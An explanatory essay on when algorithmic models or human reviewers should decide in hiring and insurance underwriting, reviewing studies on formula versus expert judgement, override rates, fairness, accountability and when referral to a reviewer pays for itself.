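Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since at least the 1940s. A formula here is any fixed rule that combines test scores, interview ratings and other facts in the same way for every applicant. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The experts generally had all the information the formula used, and often more.

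The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what happened later. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were useless, and 1 means they were perfect.

| Outcome | Formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

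Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer that hires 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection process when it combines the information about them by judgement.

The main reason seems to be inconsistency. A recruiter may give most weight to the work sample for one applicant and to the interview for the next, whereas a formula applies the same weights to both. Kuncel and colleagues describe earlier findings that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements predicts outcomes better than the expert does. Such a formula contains no knowledge that the expert lacked, so experts were mostly adding error when they departed from their usual weights.

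The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. For two of the outcomes, the advantage disappeared under the strictest statistical correction, and the last row includes judgements of only 161 students. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed a wider range of studies on health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) conclude that formulas match or outperform judgement in selecting employees and students, yet practitioners seldom use them.

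People still supply much of the information that goes into the formulas. Kuncel and colleagues point out that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. An insurer could therefore send an underwriter to the bakery to rate its housekeeping from one to five, then use a formula to combine her rating with the fire history. Her rating would influence the decision even if she never overrode the result.

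These studies compared a formula alone with a person alone. Most insurers and employers that use both let the person see the model's output and decide when to depart from it. This combination could work better than either one alone.

### Managers who overrode a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied hiring at 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (highest potential), yellow or red (lowest). Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed, because new hires received weeks of paid training and half of them left within 99 days.

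The test itself helped. Its introduction went with stays about 25% longer, after adjusting for location, date and other differences.

The researchers then counted *exceptions*, in which a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant was not hired. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Seven greens were passed over for that yellow, which makes seven exceptions. The maximum is 40, which would result from hiring four yellows, so the manager's exception rate is 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

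When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, new hires stayed for 6% to 7% less time. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Managers also didn't seem to be trading shorter stays for better work. Output per hour, which the researchers had for about a quarter of hires, was no higher under managers who made more exceptions.

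This is good evidence that many overrides were mistakes, but nobody assigned exception rates at random. The data also included hires but not offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down looks as if he had overruled the test. The researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, where it is less likely that all the green applicants declined.

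The result doesn't show that managers should never override the model's recommendation. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said that the pattern was not uniform across managers, and that firms should guide human judgement rather than remove it. The job was also favourable for a test, because people worked alone on a single task and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. A manager hiring for a complex job in her own team may know more of what a questionnaire misses.

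### Outcomes that nobody observes

Employers and insurers see results only for the people they hire and the businesses they cover, so they learn how only some overrides turned out. An employer can later check whether a recruiter was right to hire someone the model recommended rejecting, but usually can't check whether she was right to reject someone the model recommended.

Employers see how well people perform only if they hire them, which can make a good model look bad. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 100 applicants, and a recruiter hires ten of them who impressed her at interview. Seven do well. Because she didn't pick the ten at random, the employer can't conclude that 70% of the model's rejections are mistakes. If 27 of the other 90 would have done well, the model was right about 66 of the 100. The recruiter was also right to override it for seven of the ten. From what the employer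 observed, the number of good workers among the 100 could be anywhere from seven to 97.

Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Among these applicants, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. These late hires aren't typical of everyone who was passed over, because they were still available and somebody eventually chose them.

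In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same recorded interviews with about 1,000 applicants for technology jobs. About a year later, the researchers checked the LinkedIn profiles of all the applicants they could find, whatever their scores. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. When the analysis included both scores, the recruiters' score added less than one point, which could easily be chance.

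The recruiters scored recordings and couldn't ask questions, so they had little chance to learn anything the tool didn't have. Finding a job somewhere is also different from doing well in the job the applicant sought. Avery and colleagues report that most of the 100 largest US companies use this tool, so some applicants may have found work partly because it scored them highly for another employer.

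A third remedy uses differences between reviewers. Suppose an insurer assigns similar businesses to two underwriters at random, 1,000 each. The stricter one accepts 800, of which 80 make a claim. The more lenient one accepts 900, of which 99 make a claim. If the lenient underwriter accepted the same kinds of business as her colleague plus 100 more, those extra 100 produced 19 claims, a rate of 19%, compared with 10% for the businesses the stricter underwriter accepted. The insurer can then estimate the claim rate for businesses that only the stricter underwriter declines, but not for those that both decline.

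The most direct remedy is to pick a few rejected cases at random and let them through. An employer whose model removes 800 applicants could interview 40 of them without telling the interviewers which applicants the model had rejected. An insurer could insure a few small businesses that it would normally decline, but it would have to pay their claims.

### Decisions based on better interviews

Several recent experiments used AI to gather information and left the decision to people. In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, about 70,000 applicants for real jobs were randomly assigned to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

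In one experiment, applicants whom an AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the number who started work and stayed at least a month rose by 18%. If both figures are per applicant, the number who stayed a month rose by about 5% per offer (1.18 divided by 1.12), so recruiters don't seem to have made the extra offers by accepting worse candidates. According to the review, the experiment covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job, and some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical problems.

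In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether extra information helps reviewers. All 1,108 candidates in their first experiment had completed an AI interview for a junior technical job. Some recruiters saw only the résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had picked whom then interviewed the finalists. The pass rate was 46% for finalists picked with the report and 29% for the others.

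The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment found a similar difference but was too small to rule out no effect. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, which makes the AI interviewer. Passing an interview also isn't the same as doing the job well. Even so, recruiters who saw the report picked people with weaker résumé scores who then did better. A useful override should work this way, with the reviewer departing from one model's score because she has information that the score leaves out.

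Both experiments show that people's decisions can improve when AI gives them evidence. No model made final decisions in either experiment, so neither shows whether people made better final decisions than a model would have made with the same interviews.

### Whether people make the results fairer

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, the Danish study of recruiters who could look at or skip an AI's recommendations, compared men's and women's chances of selection over 27 months. Its parity ratio is a woman's chance divided by a man's, among everyone whose CV was available in the database, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

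| Who selected the candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| The model alone, using its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* represented the model alone by assuming that recruiters would have contacted the top recommendations without checking them. The study suggests that the model may have learned from data from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

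The comparison between the model and the recruiters who checked its work is fairly convincing because the researchers compared them on the same jobs. The ratio was 0.71 for the model's top recommendations and 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. Recruiters improved the balance when they chose from the recommended list (0.79) and improved it more when they then searched for further candidates (0.88).

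It is much less certain that recruiters with AI were fairer than those without it, because the recruiters chose which jobs to use it for. The paper reports a significant difference of 0.063, but the averages it gives differ by only 0.041.

The ratio is also a limited measure of fairness because it compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job. If most vacancies are for electricians and most electricians are men, the ratio will be below 1 even if recruiters treat every electrician alike. The company also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

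Avery and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Men were 59% of the applicants with scored interviews, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. People from underrepresented racial groups made up 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. A reviewer who overrode this tool at random would probably have made its shortlist less diverse, whereas the Danish recruiters made their tool's shortlist more balanced. Employers also can't rely on reviewers to correct a biased model, since most participants in the University of Washington experiment followed one.

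A balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring either. *Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Constraints on Human Hiring Decisions* models a company whose algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women from a mostly male pool. An unbiased manager then hires the best person on the shortlist. The result depends partly on how closely the manager's assessment matches the algorithm's. Suppose 80 men and 20 women of equal average ability apply, and the algorithm shortlists the five best of each. The shortlist then contains the top 6% of the men and the top 25% of the women. If the manager judges much as the algorithm does, she will usually prefer one of the men.

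### Evidence on underwriters

None of these studies involved insurance underwriters, and there is little evidence on whether underwriters' overrides reduce losses. The best-known study of their judgement measured consistency. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a "noise audit" at an insurance company, in which underwriters independently priced the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of the average of the two. For the bakery, one underwriter might charge $5,000 and another $8,800. The survey by Pui and Feddersen found an even larger gap.

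When two underwriters set very different premiums for the same case, at least one premium must be far from the right one, but an audit that compares them can't show which. A model that always gives the same answer for the same case removes this disagreement, though its answer may still be wrong. Suppose the right premium is $10,000 and the model always gives $9,000. Underwriters are right on average, but each one typically misses by $3,000, so the model is closer than most individual underwriters. The average of 16 independent underwriters would typically miss by only about $750 and would usually be closer than the model, but an insurer that sends each case to one underwriter doesn't get that benefit.

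The research on formulas gives some reason to doubt overrides based on the same form that the model used. It is less informative about overrides by an underwriter who has visited the building or phoned the owner. Human judgement is therefore probably more valuable for large, unusual properties than for standard small shops, but insurers would need claims data to confirm this.

Few insurers could quickly confirm that their underwriters improve on the model's recommendations. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, underwriters accepted ten businesses that the model recommended declining. If 2% of such businesses have a serious fire each year, the insurer should expect one fire among the ten every five years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that overridden cases had twice the fire rate of comparable ones, 4% instead of 2%, it would need about 1,140 cases of each kind, followed for a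 year. At ten overrides per 1,000 submissions, that means 114,000 submissions. The insurer would learn nothing from the 16 businesses that underwriters declined against the model's recommendation, because it would never see their claims. It would get an answer sooner by studying smaller, more frequent claims, or cases where underwriters changed the premium, because those businesses stay insured.

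### Recommendations designed to complement the reviewer

Combining people with a model often fails to improve on whichever performs better alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles, in only 16 of which people with AI advice outperformed both unaided people and the AI. It also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

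One reason may be that developers usually design recommendations as if the model would decide alone. McLaughlin and Spiess tested an alternative with 1,083 people who made hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. Each participant knew which job an applicant wanted, and the model knew only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Every engineer was a good hire, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. A perfectly rational decision-maker who knew only the job, or only the personality type, would have been right 76% of the time.

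The *predictive* model recommended whatever was right most often for each personality type. The *complementary* model did the same but only counted applicants from the other two jobs, since participants could already see that engineers were good. The two models differed only on type E. Most type E applicants were good, but only a minority of the non-engineers were, so the predictive model recommended hiring every type E applicant and the complementary model recommended hiring none. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

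| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, with gaps | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, with gaps | 80.1% |

Participants would have rejected good engineers if they had always followed the complementary model's advice. They departed from its advice in 25.6% of decisions, compared with 19.7% for the predictive model, but they made more correct decisions with the complementary model. An employer that chose between the two by agreement rate would therefore have picked the predictive model, despite its worse results.

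McLaughlin and Spiess show mathematically why this can happen. If advice never pushes people in the opposite direction, its benefit depends only on the decisions it changes:

benefit of advice = value of people hired only because of it − value of people rejected only because of it

Suppose a good hire counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. Advice leads a recruiter to hire ten people she would otherwise have rejected, eight of them good, which adds 6. It also leads her to reject five people she would otherwise have hired, only one of them good. Hiring those five would have been worth −3, so rejecting them adds 3, and the total benefit of the advice is 9. Correct advice about someone she was going to hire anyway adds nothing.

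Complementary advice was unusually easy to design in the experiment because the researchers knew exactly what participants knew, and participants could see a chart of how job and personality type determined who was good. A real employer doesn't know what its recruiters learn from a phone call. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the model on the mistakes that people make without advice, so that its recommendations focus on cases where people need help. To do this, the employer needs judgements that its recruiters made before seeing a score. It also needs to know which of those judgements were wrong, including some about people it never hired.

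## Deciding how much influence each should have

Accuracy is one reason to give a model or a reviewer more influence, but people also want decisions that someone can explain, reconsider and answer for. Writers on the subject disagree about how much accuracy to give up for such decisions, and about whether adding a reviewer leads to them.

### Letting the better predictor decide

If a model is right more often than the people who overrule it, overrides do harm on average. Hoffman and colleagues took this view of managers who hired against a job test's ratings, and concluded that many did so because they were biased or mistaken. On this view, a firm should let reviewers overrule the model only where they have shown that they improve on it.

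Some recent evidence supports going further and removing people from the clearest cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants could search the web and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had just followed the AI.

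The averages were similar, but results differed greatly between cases. When the AI was confident, participants did worse than the AI, mainly because they overrated their own information. When it put the odds at 50–50, they were right 62% of the time. The best design therefore let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and left the other cases to people.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
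|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| People decide everything without it | 67.3% |

The results of a second experiment with new participants came within 1.6 percentage points of each prediction. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best mix of people and AI would barely beat the AI alone.

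But statements in a fact-checking test have agreed correct answers, while a hiring model predicts only the outcome someone chose for it. A model that predicts how long people will stay may pick people who sell less. Average accuracy also doesn't show whom the mistakes harm. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, the recommender's lists had a worse gender balance than the recruiters'. The argument for limiting overrides is therefore strongest where people agree on the outcome and can measure it, as with claims from small shops.

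### Individual consideration and someone to answer for the result

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a role for people on different grounds, those of *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide this. A model scores the bakery by how similar businesses have fared, so making it more accurate wouldn't provide individual justice.

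According to *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), such consideration involves the decision-maker looking at all of a person's circumstances instead of a limited set of facts, which is difficult to do perfectly. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) add in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that people who handle cases every day learn about exceptions that a model's designers can't fully anticipate. The bakery's new extinguishing system was one such exception, since the application form had no question about it.

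The philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that anyone judges individuals without generalising, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017). An underwriter who trusts an owner because the kitchen is clean relies on a belief that clean kitchens have fewer fires. If all judgment works this way, an applicant who asks for individual consideration is asking for a more precise generalisation, which a better model might provide.

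Schauer's objection refutes the claim that people don't generalise, but most of the argument about exceptions still holds. An underwriter can recognise that a fact matters even when nobody designed a field for it. A language model that reads the owner's emails and asks follow-up questions would narrow this advantage, so the argument doesn't justify permanent human review of every case.

Applicants may also be owed someone who can answer for the result. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that an algorithm can't be responsible because it has no will or awareness. But a person can take responsibility without reviewing each case. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal, originally about military robots, that someone of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility for what a machine does. An insurer's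 head of underwriting could do this for every automatic decline. The bakery's owner would then know who was answerable, but would still need a way to get the decision reconsidered.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that decisions about people raise moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, but they warn that people often review algorithmic output badly. An applicant who is owed a human judgment hasn't received one if a recruiter merely clicks to approve an algorithm's list.

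### Justifying the model itself

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks this problem undermines most policies that rely on human oversight. Green (2021) argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability. In an experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants judged pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

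Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before using it, and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

Under Green's proposal, an insurer would have to show that the score predicts losses among small businesses like the bakery. If the insurer also relied on underwriters to catch the model's mistakes, it would have to show how many they catch, perhaps by planting errors in test files. That requirement is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the proposal, because it calls for evidence of a reviewer's value.

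However, a justification given in advance concerns the system as a whole. A screening tool could pass every test and later misread one driver's employment dates, and he would still need someone to correct them. Green's proposal also concerns government agencies, which answer to voters. Employers don't, so a regulator or an independent auditor would have to take the public's place. Neither objection is a reason to trust an untested reviewer, but they suggest combining institutional tests with a way for individuals to appeal.

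### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer with little influence over a decision may also end up taking the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it.

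One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they mistakenly thought there was too much water in the system, and early news reports blamed human error. But other people had created the conditions for the operators' mistakes. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also left a recurring fault unrepaired.

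The haulage firm's recruiter could be in a similar position. With an hour for 400 applications, she can't realistically find the driver's misread dates, yet her name is on the rejection. The firm may have to pay in court, but she could lose her job or reputation while the tool stays in use.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became widely known. People are more likely to blame an operator who appears to have had a chance to intervene, and a reviewer with formal power to override the model always appears to have had that chance.

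Defenders of formal responsibility can reply that it makes people more careful. An underwriter who has to sign a decline and explain it to the owner has a reason to open the file. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society can't hold machines accountable in the same way.

The reply is plausible only when the reviewer has enough time and information to act on her concern. At nine seconds per application, extra care would achieve little. Responsibility can even make her more likely to defer to the model, since she has more to answer for if she accepts a business against its recommendation and the business burns down. An employer could test the effect by telling a random half of its recruiters that they will have to explain their decisions, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

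Applicants can also be wrongly blamed. Lima and colleagues warn that explaining an algorithm's decisions can give the false impression that the people affected were in control. If an insurer tells the bakery's owner that removing the fryer would have raised the score, the decline may look like the owner's fault, although the insurer chose the cut-off and the data. It is fairer to assign responsibility according to control, so that a manager who allows nine seconds per file is accountable for what reviewers miss in that time.

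### Five arrangements compared

Insurers and employers have more options than letting the model or the reviewer decide alone. The ratings below are general judgments, and a particular insurer or employer could get different results.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost | Ease of challenge | Ease of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides, and a person hears appeals | The model's, plus any net gain from appeals | Lowest | Good for those who appeal | Easy unless there is an appeal |
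| Model may approve but not reject | Reviewers can rescue wrong rejections, but wrong approvals stand | Depends on how many cases the model approves | Good, since a person considers every rejection | Hard for rejections |
| Reviewer judges before seeing the score | High if she revises well | High | Good, since the file holds both judgments | Good |
| Fixed formula combines both judgments | High if the ratings are honest and the weights sound | High | Good for errors in the inputs, poor for unexpected facts | Best |
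| Reviewer decides alone | Often lower and less consistent | High | Depends on her reasons | Easy |

Appeals take little reviewer time because most people don't make them, but this also leaves many errors uncorrected. If a model wrongly rejects 100 people, 20 appeal and the reviewer corrects 15, the other 85 wrong rejections stand. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that individual appeals can add errors as well as remove them, and that a right to appeal school grades tends to favour better-off students. It argues that appeals are better when they challenge a systematic fault in the algorithm. Under that approach, the haulage firm would respond to the driver's complaint by checking the dates of everyone the tool had rejected.

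An approve-only model can influence rejections even though a person makes all of them. If the model approves all the applications it rates highly, the reviewer knows that it did not rate highly any of those she receives, so the referral works like a recommendation to decline. The insurer can weaken this effect by mixing in a random sample of applications that the model would have approved, without marking them.

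A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the model's score can still combine the two opinions badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses *correlation neglect*, in which people treat AI advice as independent of their own information although both rest partly on the same evidence. An underwriter who worries about the bakery's two fires and then sees a low score may treat the score as a second warning, even though the model lowered it because of the same fires.

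A formula with weights based on past outcomes can allow for this overlap. It also reduces attribution to arithmetic. Suppose the model rates the bakery 40 out of 100, the underwriter rates it 70, each rating counts for half, and acceptance requires 60. The combined rating of 55 means a decline, and a model rating of 50 would have reversed it. But the underwriter can do the same arithmetic and enter 80 instead of 70 to get the result she wants. Agarwal and colleagues note this risk of exaggeration. They also found that even the best possible combination of both judgments would have been hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest.

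The formula takes less of the underwriter's time if they rate only what the model assesses poorly. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on scientific peer review in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers and ten aspects of quality. Predictions of a paper's overall score that used AI ratings of all ten aspects and human ratings of three well-chosen ones were about as accurate as predictions that used human ratings of all ten.

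Their rule favours aspects where human ratings vary in ways that the AI's ratings don't explain, and where that variation helps to predict the outcome. A large gap between human and AI ratings isn't enough, because if a model always rates housekeeping ten points too high, the insurer can subtract ten without a human review. An underwriter's visit could add a great deal, however, if the model gives every kitchen the same rating. The human ratings in the study came from an AI system's reading of existing reviews, so the savings in practice may be smaller.

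### When a referral is worth its cost

Most insurers can't afford a careful review of every case, so they need a rule for choosing which to refer. Suppose a review costs $50, a wrong decision costs $1,000, and reviewers correct 60% of the model's errors without adding any. If the model's chance of error on a case is *p*, a review saves 0.6 × *p* × $1,000 on average. It pays when

600*p* > 50, or *p* > 8.3%.

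*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) turns this kind of trade-off into two thresholds. With the figures above, the insurer would automatically accept a business if the model gave it more than a 91.7% chance of deserving cover, automatically decline one with less than an 8.3% chance, and refer everything in between. This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

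Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. If they turn a share *q* of the model's correct decisions into wrong ones, a review pays only when

*p* > (0.05 + *q*) / (0.6 + *q*).

| Correct decisions that reviewers make wrong | Review pays when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| 2% | 11.3% |
| 5% | 15.4% |
| 10% | 21.4% |

The threshold rises quickly because most of the model's decisions are correct, so reviewers have many more chances to overturn a correct decision than to fix a wrong one.

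Suppose an insurer has 1,000 applications. The model has a 2% chance of error on 800 of them, 10% on 150 and 30% on the other 50. If reviewers introduce no errors, reviewing every application costs $50,000 and saves only $27,600, while reviewing just the 200 riskier cases costs $10,000 and saves $18,000. If reviewers change 2% of correct decisions to wrong ones, the 150 cases with a 10% chance of error are no longer worth reviewing, and the insurer should refer only the 50 riskiest.

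The result depends heavily on whose losses count. If a wrong decline costs the insurer $1,000 and the applicant another $4,000, counting both losses lowers the threshold from 8.3% to 1.7%. An insurer that counts only its own losses will therefore, from the applicants' point of view, review too few cases. The calculation also omits the value of being heard and any legal minimums on human review.

The 60% isn't fixed, either. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided, so reviewers may miss more errors in apparently clear cases. They may also do worse as referrals pile up. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, warns that withholding an automated decision isn't the same as effective human oversight and may only move the uncertainty elsewhere in recruitment.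 If an applicant's answer was too vague for the model to assess, a recruiter with the same transcript will also have to guess unless she can ask another question.

The chance of error is hard to know as well. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) points out that outcomes arrive late and past decisions affect which ones are observed. It proposes letting a model decide a group of cases only when random audits with known results support doing so, and leaving the rest to people. Random audits can also catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. A tool that misreads a driver's dates may rate him unqualified with high confidence, so a rule that refers only low-confidence cases would never send his application to a recruiter.

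### Routine pricing, declined cover and hiring

Green suggests considering both how much discretion a decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. By these criteria, the case for letting a model decide is strongest when an insurer prices a routine policy. The insurer has claims data from many similar policies and can correct a poor price at renewal. If a wrong price costs $300 instead of $1,000, the original referral threshold rises to 27.8%. It would usually make sense to let the model set the price, with appeals for factual errors and regular checks for unfair patterns.

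Declining cover is different because the applicant may lose far more than the insurer does, and the insurer learns much less about wrong declines than about wrong acceptances. For this reason, the model can be allowed to approve applications but not decline them, leaving declines to an underwriter. The underwriter should be able to phone the owner or inspect the property, since rereading the same form is unlikely to reveal what the model missed.

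An approve-only model isn't really possible in hiring, because a model that fills ten jobs from 1,000 applicants has in effect rejected everyone else. People also disagree about what makes a good employee, which is a reason to give the model less influence over the final choice. But someone still has to reduce 1,000 applications to a manageable number.

A reasonable compromise is to use a tested model for the first round of screening and have recruiters read a random sample of the people it rejects. For the remaining candidates, interviewers could record their ratings before seeing any score and combine them by a formula, with written exceptions for facts that the formula leaves out. This takes more work than approving a list, so it makes most sense when the employer has only a few dozen candidates left.

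### Why an override target is a poor safeguard

An organisation worried that reviewers approve the model's recommendations automatically might require them to override, say, 10%. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. A reviewer who must override 100 can correct at most 50 errors, and her other 50 overrides would make correct decisions wrong. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore leave 50 errors, as many as if the organisation had followed the model every time. If she found only 30 of the errors, she would reverse 70 correct decisions, and errors would rise from 50 to 90.

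A lower override target would do less damage but has the same flaw. The right number of overrides depends on how many mistakes the model makes and how many the reviewer can recognise, and both change when the vendor updates the model. The reviewer can also meet any target by reversing close cases without reading them. Green notes that some official guidance treats a process as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the model too often, but argues that calling for more overrides doesn't solve the problem.

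It is better to give reviewers the means to disagree and then check the quality of their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and showing them the system's confidence level and the factors behind its output. It also recommends that, where managers judge staff by how many cases they handle, overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career.

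The same work recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements. An auditor who examined only overrides would never see the haulage driver's file, because the recruiter agreed with the tool. The auditor could also draw a random sample of agreements and compare each original application with what the software extracted. This could reveal errors the recruiter should have caught, without pressing her to change decisions that were right.
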